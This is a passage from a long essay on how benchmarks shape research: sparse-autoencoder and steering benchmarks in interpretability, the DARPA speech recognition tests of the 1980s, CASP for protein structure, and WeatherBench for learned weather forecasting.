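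No method did well on the carried digit. All results for Gemma-2 were at chance, and the best average for Llama-3.1 was 54%. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not carry a 1 at all, or may store it in a form these methods can't detect. If the mechanism had been planted, they would have known which explanation was right.

### Do the usual scores predict usefulness?

Designers of sparse autoencoders had mostly compared them by how well they reconstruct activity with a given number of active features. One measure of this is the loss recovered:

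(H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

H is the language model's usual prediction error, H* is its error when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activity, and H₀ is its error when zeros replace the activity. If these are 2.0, 2.5 and 12.0, the autoencoder recovers 95% of the loss.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, explain why an autoencoder may reconstruct a model's activity well but reveal little about the model. With unlimited features, it could give every pattern of activity its own feature and reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time, but nobody would learn anything from it. The pressure to use few features at a time can also distort them. Anything red has a colour, so an autoencoder with separate features for "red" and "coloured" needs both to represent a red object. If it instead learns "red" and "coloured but not red", it needs only one, but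 these features divide up the world in a strange way.

SAEBench evaluates sparse autoencoders on eight metrics, including loss recovered, which measures reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs, mainly on Gemma-2-2B, and found that reconstruction did not reliably predict the other scores. The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow concepts together, was slightly worse at reconstruction but best on five of the eight metrics at the usual levels of sparsity. Increasing the number of features from 4,000 to 65,000 improved reconstruction for every design but made the features of most designs worse at separating concepts. On several tasks, simple baselines beat all the autoencoders.

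Another common score measures whether people could understand a feature. A language model describes the feature from examples, and then a language model uses the description to guess which of 14 new passages will activate it. Ten of the passages are random. If none of the ten activates the feature, a model that always answers "no" is right 71% of the time.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a language model with random weights, which has learned nothing. Descriptions of these autoencoders' features scored only slightly lower than those for the trained version of the same model. A high score therefore shows that someone can describe when a feature is active, but it is poor evidence that the feature reflects something the model learned. Other metrics, such as how well a few features detect a known concept, separated the two models much more clearly.

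### Testing the benchmark with planted features

A year later, Chanin used planted answers to check SAEBench, which he had helped to create (*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, 2026). He generated artificial activity by adding up known features from a list of 16,384. He then trained 35 sparse autoencoders on it and checked whether those that recovered the true features best also scored best.

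One metric, spurious correlation removal, failed badly. It starts with a classifier trained on biographies in which, for example, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so the classifier relies partly on gender. The evaluator removes the features most related to gender and measures how much better the classifier then distinguishes professors from nurses on balanced data. With the usual ten features removed, an autoencoder built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. With 500 removed, better autoencoders tended to score worse, with a rank correlation of −0.64.

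A related metric, targeted probe perturbation, had almost no correlation (−0.03) with the truth at its usual setting. Sparse probing, which checks whether a few features are enough to detect a concept, did better, with correlations from 0.48 to 0.87 on concepts the autoencoders should have learned at least in part.

These results weaken some of the original findings, since Karvonen and colleagues had singled out spurious correlation removal as a metric that showed clear differences between designs. But Chanin's results depend on how he planted the features. When he varied the artificial model within reasonable limits, the correlation for that metric at the usual setting ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, so a researcher who had tried only the most favourable version would have endorsed it.

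He also trained four slightly different Matryoshka autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, three times each. Rankings by different metrics were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.08, and on many metrics a different autoencoder ranked first in each of the three training runs. Most new designs are small changes of this kind, so researchers often can't use SAEBench to tell whether a new one is an improvement.

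### Steering a model

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on two practical tasks. For each of 500 concepts, a method had to detect the concept in a passage and steer a model into writing about it. The tests used two layers from each of two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

The simplest way to steer uses a difference in means. Researchers collect 72 passages that contain the concept and 72 that don't, and calculate

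w = average activity with the concept − average activity without it

Researchers then add a multiple of the direction w to the model's activity while it writes. To steer with a sparse autoencoder, they instead add the direction of the feature whose label matches the concept. A language model gives each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, one each for the presence of the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0.

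| Method | Detection (1 is perfect) | Steering (2 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
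| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines at both detecting concepts and steering. A classifier that only counted words detected concepts far better than the features chosen by label, although its high score suggests the detection test was easy. Choosing features with the labelled examples nearly closed the gap in detection but didn't help with steering.

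The comparison is a bit unfair to sparse autoencoders, because most of the other methods learned from examples of each concept, while the autoencoder relied on a label that software had written for the feature. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain at least part of the result.

### The defenders' replies

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, who had also worked on MIB, replied in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) that Wu and colleagues had picked the wrong features. Some features respond when a concept appears in the text, and others make the model write about it, but few do both. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with a strong effect on the output, the steering score nearly tripled. At one layer it beat every other method that changes a model's activity, and at the other it reached 90.7% of the best score. Part of the gain came from something other than the selection, since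 their repeat of the original experiment without it also scored higher than Wu and colleagues had reported. The reason may be different instructions or an inconsistent judge.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not the best ones for steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, improved the labels instead. They matched features to tags, such as "baseball", that people had put on Stack Exchange posts. With these labels, sparse autoencoders steered about as well as LoRA, though not as well as a prompt. But LoRA's score came from AxBench, where it had to steer towards other concepts. Prompting also did better with the new labels, so LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the best matches between features and tags. Their results show that some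 features steer well, but someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept may not find a suitable feature.

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) objects to this kind of test. AxBench and similar tests start with a known concept, while sparse autoencoders may be most useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for, such as an unsuspected cause of bias in a model's answers. This is a fair point, and it would explain why methods with labelled examples win. But it also means that the benchmarks don't measure the main claimed advantage of sparse autoencoders. Researchers could test that advantage by hiding an unexpected pattern in a model's training data and seeing which tools help people find it.

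### Useful explanations may still be false

A high score for usefulness doesn't show that an explanation is true. Prompting scored highest on AxBench's steering test, but a prompt doesn't explain how the model works. Linear probes were among the best methods at detecting concepts but among the worst at steering. A probe can show that a model's activity contains some information without showing that the model uses it.

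Chanin reports that Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same data with different random seeds and found that they shared only about 30% of their features. If two such sets of features are equally useful, we can't tell from their usefulness which of them, if either, matches the concepts the model uses.

MIB's swapping test is stronger evidence, because a claim about the carried digit predicts one particular wrong answer. But a flexible method that trains on many swaps might construct features that produce the predicted answers, even though the model doesn't normally use those features. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used MIB, found that methods with more flexible, non-linear features brought substantial improvements in finding variables. These methods may have found variables that simpler ones missed, or they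 may just be better at passing the test. Running them on networks with planted variables would help distinguish these explanations.

### The position in late 2026

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, still describe the lack of standardised evaluation as a persistent problem. Researchers use incompatible metrics, show selected examples, and often leave out simple baselines. The survey proposes judging every method on five qualities:

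- whether its importance scores match the measured effects of changing the network
- how much of the behaviour it explains
- whether its findings survive a change of random seed or wording
- whether the parts it identifies cause the behaviour
- whether people can understand and use the explanation

Barez and colleagues cite MIB, AxBench and SAEBench mainly as tests of cause and effect. They call their own framework a starting point and admit that a full evaluation could be too expensive for large studies, partly because it requires experiments with people.

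Researchers do use the three benchmarks. Chanin calls SAEBench the de facto standard for sparse autoencoders, and the BlackboxNLP competition adopted MIB within a year. Arad and colleagues tested their methods on AxBench, as did Jørgensen and Hansen. But nobody seems to have counted how many interpretability papers use none of the three. New tests also keep appearing, such as *CE-Bench* (2025), which is also for sparse autoencoders.

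The main experiments also use models that are small by current standards, with at most 9 billion parameters, because researchers need access to a model's internal activity and, for many tests, a ready-made sparse autoencoder. The results may not carry over to larger models. In SAEBench, the Matryoshka design's advantage at removing spurious correlations was clear on Gemma-2-2B but absent on Pythia-160M, which is less than a tenth of the size.

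## Speech recognition before and after shared tests

Interpretability researchers have had large shared benchmarks for less than two years, which is too short to show their effect. Speech recognition has had them since the late 1980s. In the usual account, the field lost its US government funding because nobody could tell good work from bad, and it recovered when its main funder made every team take the same test. Documents from the time support much of this account, but they also show that the first test was hardly shared.

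### Pierce's criticisms

In 1966 ALPAC, a committee advising US government agencies on machine translation, reported that machines translated more slowly, less accurately and at greater cost than people, and that nobody could say when they would become useful. The committee had some test results to go on, from raters who had judged how clear and faithful human and machine translations were. US government funding for machine translation soon collapsed.

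The committee's chairman, Bell Labs executive John Pierce, criticized speech recognition in a 1969 letter to an acoustics journal, parts of which Koch and Peterson reproduce. He compared the field's appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and added, "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamor." He complained more specifically that a typical researcher built an elaborate system, spent a lot of money on it and learned nothing definite, so that the work was "an experience, not an experiment".

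Between 1971 and 1976, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, paid for one more attempt, aimed at a system that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences. Harpy, built at Carnegie Mellon University, met that target with 1,011 words. But each team had chosen its own subject and its own grammar (the rules for which words may follow which). Harpy's grammar allowed an average of about 33 words at each point in a sentence, while the one used by the research company BBN allowed nearly 200. BBN's system understood fewer than half of its test sentences, but nobody could tell how much of the gap between it and Harpy came from BBN's harder task.

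DARPA, the main public funder of speech recognition research, then stopped funding it for about a decade. Research continued at companies, including IBM, where a group under Frederick Jelinek spent those years developing the statistical methods that later became dominant.

DARPA had few ways to judge the AI research it paid for. According to a history the agency commissioned, quoted by Koch and Peterson, some programme managers in the 1980s lacked the expertise to assess the work. Researchers avoided embarrassing each other in front of the managers, so the managers relied on "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" when grantees gave talks.

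### Early comparisons on common recordings

Companies were selling simple speech recognisers by about 1980. They claimed more than 99% accuracy, according to the Saras Institute's outline of the history of speech technology. Such a claim means little if the seller chose the words, speakers and microphone used in the test.

In 1981 George Doddington and Thomas Schalk of Texas Instruments played the same recordings to seven commercial recognisers. Sixteen people had each spoken the same 20 words many times. The best machine got about 0.2% of the words wrong and the worst nearly 13%. Because the recordings were the same, the differences in error rate had to come from the machines.

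In 1985, David Pallett of the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) conceded in *Performance Assessment of Automatic Speech Recognizers* that no test could fully describe how well a recogniser works. He argued that a well-documented test on widely available recordings still gives useful information, while a poorly documented test on private recordings gives very little.

Work on shared tests extended beyond the United States. The Saras Institute's outline lists a 1980 NATO initiative that covered English, Dutch, French and German. DARPA contributed by making shared tests a routine part of a large research programme.

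### Sears or Wayne?

Sources disagree about who deserves credit for that. Koch and Peterson write that Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager, proposed the scheme in 1985, and that Charles Wayne, who had just arrived from the National Security Agency, organised the first competition in 1987. In *Emerging trends*, a tribute to Wayne, Church (2017) credits him with restarting the funding in the mid-1980s and with the emphasis on evaluation.

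Workshop records suggest that Sears started the practice. Baumann's foreword to *Speech Recognition* (1986) describes a DARPA workshop that February at which Sears, as head of the speech programme, put Pallett in charge of performance evaluation and data collection. Sears still held the post at the March 1987 workshop, according to the foreword to DARPA's *Speech Recognition* (1987). Neither foreword mentions Wayne, but he may already have been involved, since forewords leave a lot out. He ran the programme later, when the practice spread, which may be why colleagues credit him with it.

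Pallett probably deserves more credit than either account gives him. In *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (1987), he explains that the procedures followed a model from his 1985 paper.

### How the tests worked

The test data came from the Resource Management collection, for which Texas Instruments recorded people reading questions and commands about naval ships, drawn from a vocabulary of just under 1,000 words. About half of the recordings were for training and the rest for testing. Pallett's bureau chose the test sentences and sent them to the teams, who ran their own systems and reported the results. The bureau also held back some recordings for later years.

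This arrangement was less strict than a modern hidden test. The teams had the test recordings on their own computers, and in 1987 they had them for several weeks. BBN had also written the sentences that people read aloud, and both BBN and Carnegie Mellon had the full list. Pallett notes that some of the grammars had been adapted to this list, including the test sentences.

Teams had to explain their methods to each other. According to the 1986 foreword, Sears told them that cooperation was the essence of the programme and that they should use whatever worked, regardless of who had invented it. Jelinek, a guest, warned them that researchers find this hard. Koch and Peterson give a different impression, describing a contest in which the winner got the grant.

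The metric was the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

N is the number of words the person spoke, S the number the recogniser replaced with others, D the number it left out, and I the number it added. If someone says "is the fastest ship in the gulf today" and the recogniser returns "is fastest ship in the golf to day", it has left out "the" (D = 1) and replaced "gulf" with "golf". Splitting "today" into two words counts as one replacement and one addition, so S = 2 and I = 1. With N = 8, the word error rate is (2 + 1 + 1) / 8, or 50%, even though five of the eight words are right. The rate can exceed 100% if the recogniser adds enough words.

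The metric gives every word the same weight. Mistaking one ship for another counts no more than dropping "the", even though good systems often dropped "the", usually without changing the meaning. One advantage of the metric is that a program can calculate it the same way for everyone.

The program has to decide which output word corresponds to which spoken word, and it picks the pairing with the lowest total penalty. For a very bad recogniser, some wrong words match by accident. Pallett (1988), in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures*, reports a simulation by Melvyn Hunt of a recogniser that got 19.0% of words right, dropped 26.9%, and added as many words as the person had spoken. Its true word error rate was

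(100 − 19.0 − 26.9) + 26.9 + 100 = 181%

The scoring program found 19.4% of words right, 0.16% dropped and 73.2% added, an error rate of about 154% once substituted words are included. The program's own inaccuracy was negligible for a good recogniser, but it understated the errors of bad systems, so it would have made a good system's lead look smaller than it was.

### The 1987 result

The first test in 1987 compared two approaches. Carnegie Mellon's researchers had studied pictures of speech to find the features that distinguish one sound from another, and had written more than 150 rules for how pronunciations vary. BBN used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that treats speech as a series of hidden states, such as the successive parts of a sound. Each state produces certain acoustic measurements with certain probabilities. The model learns these probabilities from recordings and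 then searches for the words most likely to have produced what it hears. (People usually call Carnegie Mellon's system rule-based, although it also assigned probabilities to the sounds.)

Koch and Peterson write that BBN's system won narrowly, which surprised everyone involved, and that statistical models won decisively the next year, when five more teams took part. In their view, this was when a benchmark settled a dispute that years of argument had not resolved.

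Pallett's records show that the 1987 results from BBN and Carnegie Mellon can't be compared directly, because the teams ran different tests. BBN reported results on 100 recorded sentences from four speakers, and its system had been trained on those speakers' voices. About a month later, Carnegie Mellon reported results on a different 100 sentences from ten speakers. Its system was designed to recognize speakers who weren't in its training data, which is a harder task. The teams were also free to use their own scoring software and grammars.

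The choice of grammar alone could change a system's word error rate more than twentyfold. *Continuous speech recognition results of the BYBLOS system* (Kubala, Chow and colleagues, 1988) reports tests of BBN's system on the same task with two grammars and with none. The word error rate was 1.4% with the more restrictive grammar, 7.5% with the one that allowed about 60 words at each point, and 32.4% with no grammar.

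Even under equal conditions, 100 sentences would have been too few to establish a slight lead. They contained about 834 words per team. If both systems got around 10% of words wrong, the standard error of the difference would be

√(2 × 0.10 × 0.90 / 834) ≈ 0.015

or 1.5 percentage points, so the gap would have to reach about 3 points to be significant at the 5% level. The true threshold would be higher, because one speaker's errors tend to occur together and BBN's test had only four speakers.

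The closest thing to a shared test that month was a live test in which three visitors went to both sites and each read 30 sentences aloud. The test therefore used the same speakers for both systems, but not the same recordings, and BBN's system could first adapt to each voice using ten practice sentences.

### A fully shared test in 1988

The organisers removed most of these differences within fifteen months:

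| | March 1987 | October 1987 | June 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded test sentences | 100 for each team, all different | 160 or 200, depending on the type of system, with 100 in common | The same 300 for everyone |
| Grammar | None, and one of the team's choice | None, and one of the team's choice | None, and one standard grammar |
| Scoring software | Each team's own | Standard | Standard |

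For the June 1988 tests, researchers also agreed on a standard set of training recordings from 72 people for systems meant to work with any voice. They left out eight people from the original pool of recordings because those people were also test speakers.

Some of the rules still needed work. In the October 1987 test, 40 of the 200 sentences for systems trained on the speaker's voice were ones BBN's system had got wrong in March. Pallett's bureau had included them to show progress on hard cases, but nobody completed the analysis, and the sentences made the overall scores look worse. From June 1988, confusing words that sound alike, such as "there" and "their", no longer counted as an error when a system had no grammar to help it choose. Scores without a grammar from before and after that change aren't strictly comparable.

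Because the conditions were nearly equal, the 1988 result deserves more trust than the 1987 one. Evidence from Carnegie Mellon, which had entered the rule-based system, points the same way. Kai-Fu Lee, a doctoral student there, built a statistical system called Sphinx, a hidden Markov model that worked with unfamiliar voices. It recognised about 94% of words with the grammar that became standard, so statistical methods no longer needed the advantage of a known speaker. Lee's April 1988 results used sentences from the 1987 tests, which his university already had, so this was not a fresh test.

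### Later error rates

Error rates on the ship sentences kept falling, and the organisers moved on to harder material, including newspaper articles read aloud, news broadcasts and telephone calls. In the mid-1990s, researchers estimated that error rates were halving about every two years.

Each new task began with a high error rate, so reading these figures as a single series could make recognisers seem to be getting worse. Telephone conversations were much harder than read sentences, since people interrupt each other, mumble and change their minds mid-sentence. Speech Technology Magazine's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research* reports that word error rates on these conversations were still 25 to 30% in NIST's tests in the early 2000s, about ten times those on the simpler tasks.

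Progress also slowed for long periods despite good tests. *A brief history of speech recognition*, by the speech recognition vendor Soniox, describes the 1990s and 2000s as a time of incremental progress. It dates the next large drop in errors to 2009, when researchers began using deep neural networks to analyse the sound. By 2017 Microsoft and IBM had reached word error rates of 5 to 6% on a standard set of telephone conversations. The shared tests made this improvement easy to see, but they had been running for more than twenty years when it began.

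### How the practice spread

The speech tests soon attracted unfunded volunteers. *Benchmark tests for the ARPA spoken language program* reports that in late 1993 these included teams from Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. (ARPA was DARPA's name at the time.) The teams had no grant to win or keep, so they must have expected some other benefit, such as publicity or a reliable comparison with the leading groups.

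US agencies sponsored similar tests for other language tasks. A series of tests on extracting facts from messages began in 1987, and NIST started TREC, a yearly test of document search, in 1992. DARPA regularly evaluated machine translation, the field that ALPAC had criticised, in the 1990s. Koch and Peterson describe how the practice then reached computer vision and academic conferences, where companies came to rival the government as sponsors.

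Not everyone liked formal evaluation. One researcher complained to Mark Liberman, a former head of linguistics research at Bell Labs, that it was "like being in first grade again". Church had praised Wayne's emphasis on evaluation, but he and Kordoni later argued in *Emerging Trends* (2022) that chasing record scores crowds out more promising work. Their concern is close to Koch and Peterson's argument about the narrowing of AI research.

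### Who tells the story

Koch and Peterson base their history mainly on 45 interviews, along with archives and published sources. For this period, they interviewed DARPA and NIST staff who introduced the tests and industry researchers who invented or introduced the main statistical methods. One was John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's winning system. Their description of the interviewees doesn't mention anyone who worked on the losing system. People who ran a successful programme tend to credit the way they ran it.

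Liberman has also told the story from first-hand memory, but his account isn't independent of Koch and Peterson's, because he gave them a detailed history of the field. Memories of events more than thirty years old are also unreliable on details. The Saras Institute's outline dates the results comparing statistical and rule-based methods to 1986, while Pallett's papers from the time put the first test in March 1987. The retelling of that test as a contest on equal terms may be a similar error.

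Pallett's papers and the workshop proceedings are better evidence for what happened, since they were written before anyone knew the outcome. They don't show what would have happened without the tests, though.

### Faster computers, more data and new money

Several other things changed at the same time, as the people involved acknowledge. The magazine of the association AAAI published Wayne and Liberman's 2020 history of the DARPA programmes. AAAI's preview of it lists strong multiyear funding, larger data collections and rapidly growing computing power alongside the shared tests.

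Computing power and data alone could explain why statistical methods won. Hidden Markov models date from the 1960s. Makhoul recalls that linguists dismissed them as "dumb engineering", and Koch and Peterson attribute this largely to the lack of computers and digital recordings good enough to train them. Several DARPA teams were already using the models by the February 1986 workshop, a year before the first test. The tests therefore didn't produce the winning method, though they may have persuaded other researchers to adopt it sooner.

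The effect of funding is harder to separate from the effect of the tests. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, argue that no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time. If so, some of the benefit came from reassuring the funder, and a different form of reassurance might have worked too. This argument is weakened a little by the dates, because more than 45 people attended the 1986 workshop, so DARPA was already paying for a sizeable programme before it had any test results. At most, the promise of an evaluation had helped to secure the money.

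The DARPA programmes of the 1970s and 1980s allow a rough comparison. The first had a numerical target but no common test data, and it ended without a clear ranking of the methods. The second, with the same funder and some of the same laboratories, had common data and produced a clear ranking within about two years. This supports the view that a target isn't enough and that teams need to be tested on the same material. It is much weaker evidence about error rates, because computers had improved enormously in the meantime.

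I think there is good evidence that shared tests let DARPA and the researchers see which methods worked, at least from June 1988, and that outsiders found the tests worth joining without pay. The evidence that the tests caused error rates to fall is much weaker. The same programme supplied training recordings, which statistical models need, so even a comparison with a field that had no benchmark might not separate the effect of the tests from that of the recordings.

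According to the abstract of a 2011 talk at AAAS, a large American science meeting, DARPA began the tests partly to protect against fraud. Their most important effects may have been more modest ones, making it easier for newcomers to enter the field and for researchers to learn from each other. The Resource Management collection, for example, includes the training recordings, the material from all five tests between 1987 and 1989, and the scoring software, as the Linguistic Data Consortium's *Resource Management RM1 2.0* describes. A small group could therefore compare a new recogniser with those of BBN and Carnegie Mellon without recording any speakers.

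## Four benchmarks that came later: proteins, weather, hospital records and graphs

The speech tests came with recordings and money, so their own effect is hard to separate out, but later benchmarks give us another way to examine the effect of shared tests. Protein structure prediction and weather forecasting each had a shared test before machine learning made a famous advance in the field. Researchers who make predictions from hospital records also got one, but few used it as its designers intended, and scores barely rose. Researchers who work on graphs (networks of linked items) have had several benchmarks and still disagree about whether any is good.

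### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can read the order of the amino acids quickly, but finding the shape may take months, so biologists have long wanted to calculate the shape from the order. Before 1994, researchers usually tested a method on proteins whose shapes they could look up. They could adjust the method until it got those shapes right, so readers couldn't tell how well it would work on a new protein.

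According to the news site The Decoder, John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, in 1994 to test prediction methods on proteins with unpublished structures. The contest takes place every two years. Laboratories that have worked out a structure but not yet published it share it with the organisers, who send entrants only the amino acid sequence. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the real structures. According to a schedule for the 2024 round by Kryshtafovych, one of the organisers, the assessors work blind until a meeting shortly before the results conference in December.

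This is stricter than the DARPA speech tests, in which teams had the test recordings on their own computers. CASP entrants can't look up the answers because nobody has published them. Every round uses new proteins, much as the Virtual Cell Challenge used newly measured cells.

The main score for single proteins is the GDT_TS, short for global distance test, total score. As University of Virginia Research Computing's *CASP Competitions* explains, it measures what percentage of the protein's α-carbons (one per amino acid) lie within a threshold distance of their true positions. The full score averages four thresholds:

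GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Here P₁ is the percentage of atoms within 1 ångström (a ten-millionth of a millimetre), and P₂, P₄ and P₈ are the percentages within 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. For each threshold, a program first overlays the two structures so that as many atoms as possible fall within that distance.

Root mean square distance can rank a worse protein model above a better one. Suppose a protein has 100 amino acids. One model places 95 of them within half an ångström but misplaces the other five, at a loose end of the chain, by 30 ångströms. Another model is off by 5 ångströms everywhere. The root mean square distance is about 6.7 ångströms for the first model and 5 for the second, so the second ranks higher even though no part of it is right. On GDT_TS, the first model ranks higher, with a score of 95 against 25.

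According to CASP's call for its 2026 round, methods got the overall fold of most proteins right for the first time in 2018. In 2020, many predictions rivalled laboratory structures, thanks to AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google DeepMind. The Decoder reports that 70 of nearly 100 predictions matched laboratory accuracy. Predictions of protein complexes, in which several chains fit together, improved enormously in 2022, according to the CASP call.

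Since then, scores for single proteins have hardly moved. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, review the 2024 round, in which 110 research groups submitted more than 128,000 predictions for 101 targets. The median score of the best prediction for each protein had passed 90 in 2020, then rose slightly in 2022 and almost not at all in 2024. They argue that most predictions now agree with experiment about as well as they can, since the experimental structures contain errors too. Predictions helped an assessor suggest improvements to three of the experimental structures. The remaining failures are mostly large proteins. The best prediction scored below 90 in 21 cases, and only three of these came from targets with fewer than 500 amino acids.

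Using new proteins every round makes cheating very difficult, but it also makes progress harder to measure, because one year's set may be easier than another's. Scores for complexes rose again in 2024, and the assessor thought that easier targets might explain part of the gain. To account for this, the organisers compare entrants with public servers that run AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 on the same targets. In that comparison, AlphaFold 3 did modestly better than AlphaFold 2, and the best entrant did slightly better than AlphaFold 3.

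Moult thinks CASP at least saved time, whether or not it brought about the advance. He told *The Scientist*, in "How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs", that it gave clear evidence against some fashionable ideas that "we would have stayed at for years" otherwise. He helped found the contest, so he isn't neutral, but he saw which ideas people dropped.

CASP's tests on RNA, a relative of DNA that folds as proteins do, suggest that a good contest isn't enough to produce progress. The organisers added RNA in 2022 and had 42 targets in 2024. Deep learning did no better than older methods, and nearly all predictions were poor unless a similar structure was already known. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the public archive of structures contains far fewer RNA molecules than proteins, so networks have less to learn from. RNA prediction has made much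 less progress than protein prediction with much the same organisers and the same blind procedure, though RNA may also be harder to predict and has been in CASP for only a few rounds.

The contest nearly ended because of the funding problem that affects most benchmarks. NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, a US government grant record, lists $638,990 for the 2024 fiscal year and an end date of 31 May 2025. At that rate, a two-year round costs about $1.3 million, or a little under $12,000 for each group that entered in 2024. This excludes the laboratory work, which the experimenters do anyway for their own research. Even so, the organisers depended on a single public grant, and in 2025 another round was in doubt.

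The seventeenth round went ahead in 2026, but it is unclear who paid for it. CASP's website still names the NIH as its sponsor, though that line may be left over from the old grant.

CASP also changed what it tests. Its call to laboratories is for structures that current methods get wrong, such as antibodies bound to their targets, RNA, and proteins that take several shapes. As a rule of thumb, a structure is probably too easy if AlphaFold 3 can predict it well. This keeps the contest useful, but it makes low scores for AlphaFold 3 hard to interpret. Choosing proteins partly because AlphaFold 3 fails on them will make it look worse than it would on an ordinary sample, and may make rivals that fail on different proteins look better.

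A team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places at the results meeting in Rome, including the one for single proteins, according to 毛 and 杨 (2026) in the Chinese news agency Xinhua's report *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*. The team's system runs several prediction programs side by side and picks the best of their answers. Google DeepMind has broken up its AlphaFold team, which had largely finished the job it was set up to do, Randolph reported in August 2026 in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*.

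Other biologists have copied the format. Bigler, writing for the NIH institute that funded CASP, names two examples, CAPRI for predicting how proteins bind to each other and CAFA for predicting what they do.

### Weather forecasts

Weather services have long agreed on ways to score forecasts. They make these forecasts with physical models, which divide the atmosphere into boxes and calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. But the few researchers who tried to replace the physical models with trained neural networks had no common test.

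Rasp, Dueben and colleagues (2020), in *WeatherBench*, describe early attempts to forecast weather with machine learning. One team trained on real past weather on a very coarse grid. Two studies predicted the output of simplified climate models instead of real weather. A third group used a different record of past weather and covered only the Northern Hemisphere. All the studies reported some promise, but readers could not rank their methods because the data differed.

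WeatherBench provided a common dataset based on ERA5, a public record of past weather from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ERA5 is a reanalysis, meaning that ECMWF combined old observations with a physical model to estimate the state of the whole atmosphere hour by hour, including places where nobody had measured anything. Rasp and colleagues reduced 40 years of it to sizes that a university group could handle, the smallest with 32 × 64 grid points. Entrants could train on data from 1979 to 2016 and had to test on data from 2017 and 2018.

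The main tasks were to predict air pressure about 5.5 kilometres up, and temperature about 1.5 kilometres up, three and five days ahead. The error of one forecast is

RMSE = √[(1/N) Σ wᵢ(fᵢ − oᵢ)²]

where N is the number of grid points, fᵢ is the forecast at point i, and oᵢ is the value in ERA5. The weight wᵢ corrects for the shape of the Earth. A grid cell at 60 degrees north has half the area of one at the equator, so it counts half as much.

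The first results came with strong baselines. For pressure, forecasters usually give the height at which the air reaches a fixed pressure. Converted to metres of height, the errors were:

| Forecast | 3 days ahead | 5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat today's weather | 95 | 105 |
| Average for that week of the year | 83 | 83 |
| Linear regression | 71 | 80 |
| Simple neural network | 64 | 77 |
| Physical model on a very coarse grid | 50 | 76 |
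| Physical model on a coarse grid | 27 | 47 |
| ECMWF's operational forecast | 16 | 34 |

After five days, the neural network was hardly better than the seasonal average, and its error was more than twice that of the real forecast. Anyone using WeatherBench could see that gap. By contrast, most of the fluid-simulation articles that McGreivy and Hakim reviewed used a weak solver as the baseline. Rasp and colleagues also ran the physical model on coarse grids to give small research groups a baseline that used an amount of computing closer to their own, although they warn that nobody had tuned the model for such grids.

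### How learned forecasts overtook physical ones

Learned models caught up with physical forecasts within about three years. *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023), a successor to the first benchmark, describes their progress. Studies that used the original coarse data did not come close to the physical forecast. In early 2022 Ryan Keisler trained a network on a grid with points one degree apart and matched some operational models. Then Pangu-Weather, from Huawei, and GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, used a grid four times finer in each direction. By 2023 both had lower errors than ECMWF's main forecast on many of the standard measures.

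They also needed far less computing to run. A 15-day physical forecast at ECMWF's resolution takes about 50 minutes on 64 large computers, while GraphCast produces its less detailed forecast in about a minute on one specialised chip. Training GraphCast took much longer, at four weeks on 32 chips.

The data for the winning models came from the full-resolution ERA5, which ECMWF had already made public, not from WeatherBench. WeatherBench's finest grid had points 1.4 degrees apart, so each cell covered about 30 times the area of a cell in Pangu-Weather or GraphCast.

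They also did not keep to WeatherBench's test. Pangu-Weather trained on data up to 2017 and the GraphCast model in WeatherBench 2 on data up to 2019, so each model's training data included at least one of WeatherBench's two test years. Keisler tested on 2012, 2016 and 2020. WeatherBench may have helped them less directly, perhaps by drawing machine-learning researchers to the problem or by establishing which quantities to report. That is plausible, since several groups published work on the benchmark in 2020 and 2021. But the models could hardly have been built without ERA5, and both ERA5 and the weather services' scoring rules would have been available if WeatherBench had never been created.

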